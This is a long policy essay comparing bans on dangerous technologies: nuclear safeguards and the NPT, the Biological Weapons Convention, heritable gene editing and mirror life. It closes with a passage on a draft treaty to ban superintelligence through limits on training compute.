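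A 90% chance of detection may deter a government quite well, because by Becker's condition the penalty has to be only about 1.1 times the gain, compared with five times when the chance is 20%. The targets also work better against a government that wants an arsenal. A government that needs five separate diversions, each with an independent 90% chance of detection, has a one in 100,000 chance of getting away with all five, compared with one in ten if it needs only one. A system designed to stop arsenals can therefore be much too weak for a first-success race.

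Inspectors could detect more diversions of nuclear material, but they would also accuse more innocent countries. The IAEA usually limits false alarms to 5% of its statistical tests. Suppose measurement errors follow a bell curve, and the instruments are just precise enough to detect 90% of diversions of a certain size within that limit. If inspectors lower the alarm threshold until they detect 99%, the false-alarm rate rises to 27%. At 99.9% it is 57%, so a plant that had diverted nothing would fail more often than it passed. Only better measurements or a second source of evidence can reduce both missed diversions and false alarms.

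Large plants are especially difficult to monitor. In 1983 the uncertainty in measuring bulk material was generally about 1%. In a plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, that would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA had already set detection goals of up to five significant quantities at a few plants that handled low-enriched uranium. It argued that a thief would still have to enrich the uranium or put it in a reactor, which would give inspectors more chances to notice.

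A government could also take a little nuclear material from each of many plants and stay below the threshold at every one. The IAEA thought this unlikely because so many people would have to take part, and said guarding against it would need a "politically unacceptable inspection regime". That judgment may well have been sensible for bombs, but it shows the agency was weighing detection against what governments would tolerate. The agency's 2022 glossary says absolute assurance is not possible and calls the deterrent effect of safeguards "essentially non-quantifiable".

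To deter violations, detection also has to lead to a penalty. The IAEA cannot physically stop a government from breaking its agreement. The agency's board can cut off assistance, ask for supplied material back and report the violation to the UN Security Council. Any further penalty depends on other governments, which rarely say in advance what they would do. A 90% chance of detection may do little to deter a government that expects its allies to block sanctions.

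### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards. Israel bombed one of Iraq's reactors in 1981, and in 1983 the IAEA wrote that Iraq had been abiding by its obligations at the time of the attack. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to search the whole country, and they discovered a secret weapons programme that employed thousands of people.

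The programme had concentrated on enriching uranium by methods Iraq had not declared. One used large electromagnets to separate the isotopes. The United States had used this method during the Second World War, then dropped it as inefficient and published much of the technology. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, the research centre that IAEA inspectors visited regularly, in buildings they had no routine reason to enter. Iraq had not yet made enough material for a bomb, though by many estimates it was within a few years of doing so.

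The inspectors had missed all this partly because governments decided what to declare, and inspectors then checked that none of the declared material had gone missing. That check is of little use against a government that enriches undeclared uranium in an undeclared plant. In 1983 the IAEA had even said its goal was to make the risk of detection high enough that a government set on getting the bomb would choose some path other than secretly diverting safeguarded material. It gave building a separate, uninspected fuel cycle as an example.

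Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a diversion from a declared plant and a 10% chance of finding a secret one. A government that picks the safer route will use a secret plant and face a 10% risk of being caught. Improving inspections of declared plants to 99% doesn't change that risk, while raising the chance of finding a secret plant to 50% makes it five times as high.

Iraq also planned to use declared material. After it invaded Kuwait in 1990, its leaders ordered a crash programme to make a single bomb from highly enriched fuel taken from safeguarded research reactors. Inspectors came about every six months, and Iraq planned to do much of the work between visits, but the war ended the programme. The table's first row describes this case, in which a government that needs only one bomb, and no longer cares about being found out afterwards, can beat the inspectors' timetable.

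### What the Additional Protocol changed

The IAEA responded with a reform programme that began in 1993 and led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. Inspectors would now check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. A government that adopts the protocol must report on its uranium mines, nuclear research and equipment manufacturing, and must let inspectors into more places at short notice, including some with no declared nuclear material. Inspectors also began to swab surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium and plutonium, which can reveal work that a government has hidden.

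These changes raise the chance of finding a secret plant, the task at which the older system was weakest. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. But it is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can refuse it, although refusing attracts attention.

The protocol still only reduces the rate of undetected violations. The IAEA said the strengthened system was meant to increase "the likelihood of detecting" secret programmes. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, even the agency's director of safeguards conceded that the new powers could not ensure that it would discover every undeclared activity.

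### Suppliers and the Khan network

Governments have also tried to keep precursors from would-be builders. Until the mid-1950s, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain treated sharing nuclear technology as a crime. They then released most of it, except for enrichment methods. By 1983 at least ten countries had acquired enrichment technology, and the IAEA estimated that 20 to 25 were technically able to separate plutonium. The IAEA concluded that embargoes had slowed the spread, but would become less effective and might push some countries to develop their own uninspected industries.

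In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The reactor was not under IAEA safeguards. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978. Its members agree to export reactors, enrichment plants and similar equipment only under safeguards. After the discoveries in Iraq, they added a second list of "dual-use" goods, such as precision machine tools, that also have ordinary industrial uses. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own export licences.

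Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, found a way around these controls. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of a European enrichment company. He took home designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and the names of the firms that made their parts. Khan then ran Pakistan's enrichment programme and bought much of what it needed from European companies, often as components that the control lists did not yet cover.

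From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates sold the technology on to customers including Iran, North Korea and Libya. Their network had middlemen in Dubai and several European countries, and a factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya. The network also gave Libya a bomb design. In October 2003 American and European officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

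The network only partly defeated the controls. Libya had spent years and a great deal of money without getting a working enrichment plant, so buying the parts was evidently not enough. But Libya was an NPT member under safeguards, and intelligence agencies, not inspectors, exposed its programme. The suppliers' rules were also based on the assumption that only a few advanced countries could make the equipment. Once Pakistan could make it and a workshop in Malaysia could copy it, the governments that followed the rules no longer controlled the whole supply.

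### Who got the bomb

Counts of nuclear weapons programmes vary because governments hide them and researchers disagree about what counts as one. On the lists political scientists commonly use, about 30 states have seriously explored building nuclear weapons, between 16 and 20 have started a programme, and ten have succeeded.

| State | First weapon or test | Relation to the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China | 1945–1964 | Before the treaty |
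| Israel | About 1967 (never confirmed) | Never joined |
| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| South Africa | About 1980 | Outside; joined in 1991 after dismantling its weapons |
| Pakistan | Late 1980s (tested in 1998) | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

Three more states, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and gave them up. No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty.

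Six states acquired the bomb in the 25 years from 1945 to 1969, and four did in the 57 years from 1970 to 2026. Had the earlier pace continued, about 14 would have done so since 1970. It is hard to say how much of the slowdown the Non-Proliferation Treaty caused, because the countries with the strongest motives and the best industry probably built their bombs first, which would have slowed the pace anyway.

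No new state has acquired the bomb since 2006. This is weak evidence that the rate has fallen further, because at one new state every 14 years, there would be a 25% chance of a 20-year gap by luck.

North Korea shows what can happen when detection works but enforcement fails. It delayed its first full inspections until 1992, and the inspectors soon found that their samples did not match its account of the plutonium it had separated. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the decision one day before it took effect. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal. It claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice because the rest had run out in 1993.

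Other governments had about 14 years between the first clear evidence that North Korea was cheating and its first nuclear test. They tried sanctions, aid and negotiation, and the 1994 deal probably delayed the bomb by several years. The United States also considered bombing the main reactor site, but an attack might have started a war that killed very large numbers of people in South Korea. Early warning prevents a project only if some government is able to stop it and willing to accept the consequences.

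### Did the treaty make the difference?

Several researchers have tried to measure what leads countries to seek nuclear weapons. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) modelled proliferation as a hazard rate, using data on 154 countries from 1945 to 2000 to estimate how the chance of exploring, pursuing or acquiring nuclear weapons varied with each country's circumstances. Countries were more likely to proliferate if they had hostile rivals and enough industrial capacity, and less likely if a great power protected them or they traded heavily with the rest of the world.

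Models like this estimate how much each condition multiplies a country's yearly chance of starting a nuclear weapons programme. Suppose that chance is 0.5%, and a dangerous rival triples it. The chance of starting a programme within 30 years then rises from 14% to 36%. If a protective ally cuts the yearly chance back to 0.5%, the 30-year chance returns to 14%. Security guarantees and trade may therefore matter as much as inspections, and neither has an obvious equivalent for a company or a terrorist group.

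The evidence on whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) itself reduces proliferation is mixed. *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Jo and Gartzke, 2007) found that members were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that the treaty had not deterred proliferation globally. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of 13 quantitative studies found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, while the other seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship. Only ten states have acquired nuclear weapons, so recoding one or two cases can change a study's result.

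A larger problem is that countries choose whether to join. Suppose 80 of 100 countries have no interest in the bomb and sign the treaty, while the other 20 stay out to keep the option open, and ten of those 20 start programmes. There would have been ten programmes without the treaty too, but it looks extremely effective because half of the non-members have a programme and none of the members do.

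Some governments that wanted the bomb joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty because their allies insisted. South Korea, for example, had a weapons programme in the early 1970s and ratified the treaty in 1975 under American pressure. Other leaders who wanted a bomb came to power after their countries had joined, and leaving would have exposed their plans. The treaty may have restrained these governments. Researchers can't easily tell them apart from governments that were never interested, because a government that secretly wants the bomb has good reason to look uninterested.

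Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most serious attempt to deal with this, in a 2016 study that CSIS describes in detail:

1. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in each year, given its circumstances.
2. They paired members with non-members that were otherwise very similar, including in that likelihood.
3. They compared how often the two groups pursued or acquired nuclear weapons.

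The estimated chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and 1.14% inside it, or 83% lower. Hidden differences between members and non-members could explain some of this gap, but they would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. CSIS considers this the most credible statistical evidence so far on whether the treaty curbs proliferation, but warns that the question may never be settled.

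Among 100 countries like those in the study, an 83% reduction would mean about one pursuing the bomb in an average year instead of six or seven. That would be a great success for a policy meant to lower the rate, but even one country is a problem if the aim is outright prevention.

A treaty can be useful even if it mostly attracts countries that would have complied anyway. Kaplow (2015) argues that a government's record across several agreements can reveal its intentions, since governments that accept every optional commitment are probably sincere. Inspectors and intelligence agencies can then concentrate on the rest. But the most dangerous projects might belong to governments that sign everything to look sincere, as Iraq's membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests.

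### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members normally meet every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed outcome, the third failure in a row. Diplomats from 130 states had negotiated for four weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). An important obstacle was a sentence in the draft saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran refused, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites.

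The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all broke down over a single regional issue. Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that review conferences should not focus on such issues, even if they can't ignore them. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

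The failure did not change anybody's legal obligations, and safeguards continue as before. The treaty also survived the two previous failures without losing a member. Non-nuclear states have long said they gave up the bomb in exchange for progress on disarmament, and the more serious risk is that a few capable countries will gradually decide the exchange is no longer worth it. A ban on any other technology would also have to survive decades of disputes over unrelated wars.

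### Why the success transfers only partly

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect 25 years after the first atomic bomb was built, and it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. If completing the first bomb had caused a catastrophe, the treaty would have come too late to prevent it.

Each further nuclear state also does only part of the possible harm. It adds to the risk of war, accidents and theft, but other countries can usually deter it from using its weapons, as they have with North Korea so far. Keeping the number at nine instead of 25 is therefore very valuable. Nine states form 36 possible pairs and 25 form 300, which matters if the main danger is a war between two nuclear states. In a first-success race, where the first success does all the harm, a regime with the same record would have failed by 1974, when India carried out its test.

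Nuclear weapons are unusually easy to control in some respects. Making the material for a bomb took most countries years and required large plants. The IAEA noted in 1983 that nuclear material is much easier to detect and measure than explosives, poison gas or bacteria. Regulators of another technology that needs a similarly scarce and visible precursor could borrow a good deal from nuclear safeguards, particularly routine accounting and export controls. Inspectors would have much less to count if the technology had no such precursor.

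The treaty's hierarchy may be the hardest part to copy. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have a strong interest in stopping others from getting the bomb, and the rules restrict them relatively little. They accept inspections only by voluntary offer. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusion about them for 2024 covered only material in "selected facilities". If a technology is too dangerous for anyone to complete, the most powerful countries also have to stop and let inspectors verify it. The IAEA has decades of experience inspecting countries without the bomb, but little experience verifying that a great power has given up something it wants.

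## Bans on biological weapons, heritable gene editing and mirror life

Biological weapons require no material as easy to count as enriched uranium. Bacteria multiply, so a programme can start from a few cells, and the tanks that grow them for a weapon can also grow them for a vaccine. Despite this, governments and scientists have tried to ban several biological projects. The treaty against biological weapons failed to stop the largest such programme in history. The restraint on editing the genes of human embryos failed once and then recovered. Since 2024 a group of scientists has been trying to stop anyone from creating "mirror life", which does not exist yet.

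### A total ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members, now almost every country, promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins except in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification. Unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it doesn't let any state keep its weapons.

The exception for peaceful work is hard to avoid, because researchers need dangerous microbes to develop vaccines. But it means that whether a flask of microbes is legal depends on what its owner intends to do with it. The 1946 consultants had wanted to spare nuclear inspectors from having to judge intentions.

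The Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States accepted these terms partly because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. American officials thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian drug and vaccine institutes, alongside its older military laboratories. At its height the programme employed perhaps 60,000 people. A factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could reportedly have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax within ten months of an order to mobilise. According to Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, the country also stockpiled tonnes of smallpox virus.

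Outsiders got a strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some leading Western scientists found that plausible. The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989, and from Alibek, who moved to the United States in 1992. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year. American and British teams visited some of the civilian sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the US State Department has since concluded that Russia still has an offensive programme.

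The Soviet weapons program employed tens of thousands of people and ran for 14 years under a total ban before a senior insider revealed it. The lack of a catastrophe is little evidence that the treaty worked, because the Soviet government controlled whether to use its weapons and anthrax rarely spreads from one person to another. Smallpox spreads easily between people. In 1971 ten people caught it in and around the Kazakh port of Aralsk, probably because of a Soviet weapons test, and three died. Health officials ended the outbreak by vaccinating about 50,000 people, which they could do only because a vaccine already existed.

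### Why the members never agreed on inspections

In 1995 the Convention's members began negotiating a protocol that would add inspections. Under the 2001 draft, governments would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors would visit a random selection of them, and any member could ask for an investigation of a suspected violation. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the inspections would not catch cheats but could expose the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence laboratories. The negotiations collapsed because they required consensus.

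The American objection was probably right about detection. Suppose countries declare 5,000 sites with suitable equipment, and inspectors visit 100 of them at random each year. A secret programme at one of those sites would have an 18% chance of being visited within ten years, and its staff might be able to clean the tanks before the inspectors arrived. A programme at an undeclared site would never be visited at random.

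However, the United States compared the protocol with reliable detection, when the actual alternative was no inspections. With such a protocol in force, other governments could have formally demanded an investigation after the Sverdlovsk leak, and a refusal would have been revealing. The protocol would have been a modest form of rate reduction. Members set up a working group in 2022 to reconsider verification, but the Convention still has no inspectors.

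In *Differential Technology Development*, the philosopher Sandberg reviews bans on technologies from margarine to nuclear weapons and concludes that none has been completely effective. But he thinks the strong taboo against biological weapons is reducing their spread, at least for now.

### The first gene-edited children

Doctors can edit genes in a patient's blood cells without affecting the patient's future children, but a change made to an embryo is present throughout the body, including the eggs or sperm, and can pass to every later generation. Many countries had banned such heritable editing by the 2010s, some under a 1997 European convention. A committee of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, supported gene therapy only "without enacting modifications for descendants", as UN News (2015) reported. Scientists at an international summit in December 2015 agreed that it would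 be irresponsible to go ahead with heritable editing before researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had reached broad agreement.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had made heritable edits anyway. He had used CRISPR, a cheap and widely available tool for cutting DNA, on the embryos of twin girls to try to disable CCR5, a gene HIV uses to enter cells. A third child from the project was born in 2019. The project had little medical justification, since clinics already had safe ways to stop a father with HIV from infecting his children. The edits also did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and one twin still had a working copy of the gene.

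Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade what He Jiankui did, but they carried no clear criminal penalty. Chinese investigators said he had forged ethical approval documents and avoided official supervision. Some foreign scientists knew of his plans and did not report them. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000.

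China then changed its criminal code, and since 2021 anyone who implants an edited embryo can go to prison for up to seven years. In Russia, the biologist Denis Rebrikov proposed editing embryos in 2019, but the health ministry called the idea premature. A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Five of those 75 allowed exceptions, and no country expressly permitted the practice. Nobody announced another birth from an edited embryo for at least six years after the third.

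Governments could restore restraint on heritable gene editing because its first successful use was not catastrophic. The edits may have harmed three children, who deserve lifelong medical care, but could spread only to those children's descendants. A prison sentence and a new law a few years later were therefore still useful. If the twins had carried a new contagious disease, the same response would have come too late.

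The restored restraint on heritable gene editing now faces commercial pressure. In 2025 at least two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, said they were researching embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Since 2015 a recurring condition in the US Food and Drug Administration's budget has stopped the agency from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The condition doesn't stop privately funded laboratory work, and a company could look for a more permissive country. In May 2025 three international gene and cell therapy organisations asked for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing.

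### The hazard from mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms of these and its other molecules. Scientists might be able to make one in a laboratory, but evolution can't produce one from existing life because all of these molecules would have to reverse at once.

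In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should try. Some of them had held the creation of mirror bacteria as a long-term goal, and most had at first doubted that it was dangerous. The argument of Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, runs as follows:

1. Mirror bacteria could probably grow outside the laboratory, because some common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness.
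2. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to mirror ones. In experiments, mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies.
3. Bacteria often get through small breaks in the skin or gut. The body normally kills them, but mirror bacteria might multiply unchecked.
4. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to eat them. They could therefore spread like an invasive species.
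5. Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

Adamala and colleagues cannot rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They call their analysis "necessarily uncertain".

A mirror bacterium would harm nobody while sealed in a laboratory, so whether the first success would be a catastrophe depends on whether its makers could contain it. Scientists could make it dependent on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature. Adamala and colleagues reply that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, that accidents happen even in high-security laboratories, and that once a contained version existed, another group could fairly easily make one without the safeguard. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror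 Life*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) also warn that containment and defence might become impossible with the first successful experiment.

Nobody is close to that experiment. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that it is 10 to 30 years away. The geneticist George Church, who signed the *Science* article, said "It's less than a year" in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (May 2025), but that year has passed and nobody has made a mirror organism. James Smith, who directs a fund that organises discussions of the risk, told 80,000 Hours that people estimate making one would cost $500 million to $1 billion.

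### Chemists who want to keep working

Living things struggle to break down mirror molecules, which makes the molecules useful but might also make mirror bacteria dangerous. Zhu (2025), a biologist at Westlake University in China whose group makes such molecules, reports that dozens are in development as drugs for cancer, infections and other diseases. A mirror drug can stay in the body longer and provoke a milder immune response. Mirror enzymes might one day digest plastic waste without decaying themselves.

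Zhu thinks restricting basic research now would be premature, and compares a ban with outlawing alternating current long before cities had electricity. His group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. Since 2016 it has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in a cell, and it is still years from finishing. A bacterium needs hundreds to thousands of components, and no laboratory has assembled even an ordinary living cell from its parts.

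Zhu has joined more than a dozen researchers in a voluntary commitment to prevent dangerous organisms from being made. He disagrees with the warning mainly about what to restrict by law and when.

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts the hazard itself. According to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, he points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also argues that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. But *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggest few existing antibiotics would work. Even if Perrin is right about antibiotics, they would help patients and farm animals much more than forests.

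Evidence could narrow this disagreement without anyone building a mirror cell. The Centre is offering grants for experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work. A ban on mirror cells therefore doesn't have to stop the research that might show the ban is unnecessary, as early bans often do.

### Where to draw the line

Almost everyone in the debate accepts some mirror chemistry, and almost nobody wants mirror bacteria. Researchers have proposed several places to stop between the two:

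| Proposed limit | Who supports it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No research that aims to create mirror life | Adamala and colleagues, among many others | Research with other aims could still supply the parts |
| No complete mirror genome, and no full set of mirror proteins | Adamala and colleagues | Leaves many earlier steps open |
| No mirror ribosome | Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Gives up a tool that could speed up drug discovery |
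| New rules once someone assembles an ordinary living cell from natural parts | Zhu | May leave too little time to agree on rules |

Fady says he could accept a mirror ribosome if nobody ever put it into a cell. That condition would be hard to enforce, because anyone who had the ribosome would already have overcome one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell.

Slides from a workshop at the US National Academies propose a series of barriers where scientists and society would stop and decide whether to continue. An early one is making an ordinary ribosome from scratch. The slides cite human gene editing, where a barrier between treating patients and altering embryos allowed doctors to develop treatments for sickle cell disease. This example suggests that barriers can preserve a technology's benefits, but it is less reassuring about safety, because He Jiankui crossed that barrier within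 a few years of CRISPR's invention.

Sebastian Oehm, who signed the *Science* warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, therefore wants the limit set well short of a mirror organism. He told BBC Science Focus that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome". Someone could break an early limit without causing the catastrophe, and governments could then respond as China did to He Jiankui.

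Zhu's checkpoint relies on the mirror version of a cell taking much longer to build than the ordinary one, which would leave time for new rules. It may well take longer, but the gap would have to be long, because the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated for six years without result. It would be safer for governments to agree on the rules now and have them take effect automatically at the checkpoint.

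Besides limits on research, Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring who buys the building blocks of mirror DNA. They want anyone who tries to create a mirror organism to face several difficult and expensive steps, so that one lapse isn't enough to let them succeed. Another proposal would let DNA companies sell a few mirror genes but nothing resembling a whole genome.

### What funders and governments have decided

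As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation gave two grants totalling nearly $4 million to researchers who hoped to build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). That is less than 1% of the estimated cost of creating a mirror cell. Chinese and European public funders also supported related work. Ireland reports that these projects have since shrunk or ended and that several American funders now refuse to pay for attempts to create mirror life. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. In Think Global Health, two signatories of the *Science* article describe scientists warning against a technology that some of them had spent years pursuing.

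By April 2025, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for governance to prevent mirror life. The UNESCO committee that had opposed heritable editing went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026, *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, proposed a global forum to set "red lines" well before anyone could build the organism. None of these statements is binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) hopes that voluntary commitments by scientists and funders will prepare the way for government action to ensure that nobody can create mirror bacteria.

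The United States took the strongest step in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote extends the bar to creating mirror organisms. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Institutions that receive federal money must also report privately funded work of this kind every year.

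The policy has two gaps that matter for mirror life. First, it only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and it acknowledges that stopping all such research would require new legislation. After Congress barred federal funding in 1996 for research that destroys human embryos, private research continued and some states funded the work themselves, according to Sandberg. Second, the policy exempts most purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, although officials will monitor developments that combine biology and AI.

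RAND's researchers have also considered a ban on mirror cells through the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty already covers mirror bacteria built as weapons, but it doesn't clearly cover those built out of scientific curiosity. To ban those too, its members would have to agree that no peaceful purpose can justify building mirror bacteria, and they would still have no inspectors to check compliance.

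### Timing, demand and the number of laboratories

A ban is easier to agree on before anyone has something to lose from it. By 1972 the Soviet Union already had biological weapons, along with laboratories and officers whose careers depended on them. No country has a mirror-bacteria industry, and Adamala and colleagues argue that chemists can make useful mirror molecules without the bacteria. If the danger turns out to be exaggerated, a ban on the bacteria alone will have done little harm, but a broader ban that also stopped mirror drugs could do a great deal.

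Acting early has worked before, though for less attractive technologies. In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when few people want the technology, when it needs large and visible facilities, or when one authority can decide and enforce. He thinks the ban on human cloning has held simply because demand is so low. Demand for embryo editing is also low, since most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos tested instead. Demand could rise if companies offered to make children healthier or more intelligent than their parents.

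Demand for mirror bacteria also looks low, but Kalra and colleagues list reasons someone might still try to make them. Scientists might reject the warnings or believe they could control the organism, and a government might imagine that the organism could serve as a controllable weapon. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how badly one country can misjudge what another wants. American officials saw little military value in such weapons, while Soviet leaders put tens of thousands of people to work on them.

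The more laboratories are capable of developing a banned technology, the more reliably each one has to refrain. To keep the chance that any of them succeeds within 30 years at 1%, each of ten laboratories could have about a one in 30,000 chance of success per year, while each of a thousand could have only about one in three million. Embryo editing is already closer to the thousand-laboratory case, since a small team with a fertility clinic's equipment can attempt it. Mirror life is closer to the ten-laboratory case because it would cost $500 million or more, so a few large funders can stop most of the plausible projects by refusing to support them. This advantage will shrink if the cost falls.

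Kalra and colleagues want the United States to use that time to build trust with other scientific powers, especially China, through open research and shared assessments of the risk. The July policy may make this harder, because it also bars federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", and the executive order behind it gives China as an example. Kalra and colleagues also recommend that the United States commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is trying. Soviet officials told their scientists that the Americans had secretly kept their biological weapons, and this belief helped to justify the Soviet programme. A country that developed mirror bacteria because a rival had done so would gain no protection, since either country's bacteria could cause infections in both.

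## Proposals to ban superintelligence

No industry depends on mirror bacteria, but several large companies are openly trying to build AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task. A ban on superintelligence therefore has to stop well-funded work already under way. Lawmakers in the United States and Britain proposed national bans in September 2026. The most detailed international plan is a draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that Yudkowsky co-founded.

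### Why the draft goes further than the NPT

Scher and colleagues modelled much of their draft agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but they ask more of members. The NPT's nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over their weapons or help others to build them. Under Article I of the draft, a member promises not to build superintelligence and to stop everyone in its territory from building it. It also promises to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against projects in countries that have not joined.

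Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built by an outsider comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so a breakout by anyone "cannot be allowed to happen even once". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, survived even though three countries that stayed outside it acquired the bomb, as did one that left.

The draft treaty also aims to prevent accidents. Nobody knows which step would be fatal, so members must avoid any activity that materially advances towards superintelligence, whatever its purpose. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test for. It therefore treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the company only wanted a better chatbot. Similarly, the 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal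 Report would have made any uranium mine outside the international authority's control a violation.

An Executive Council would run the agreement, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any decision, and each could veto the work of a technical body that sets detailed rules. Other countries could join the agreement and suggest amendments, but only the council could adopt them. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI. They expect most other countries to join, partly because members could keep and buy AI chips while outsiders would normally be refused them.

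### Limits on training and chips

The central rules concern *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The last column shows how long a training run would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
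| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only listed methods | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | Over two years |

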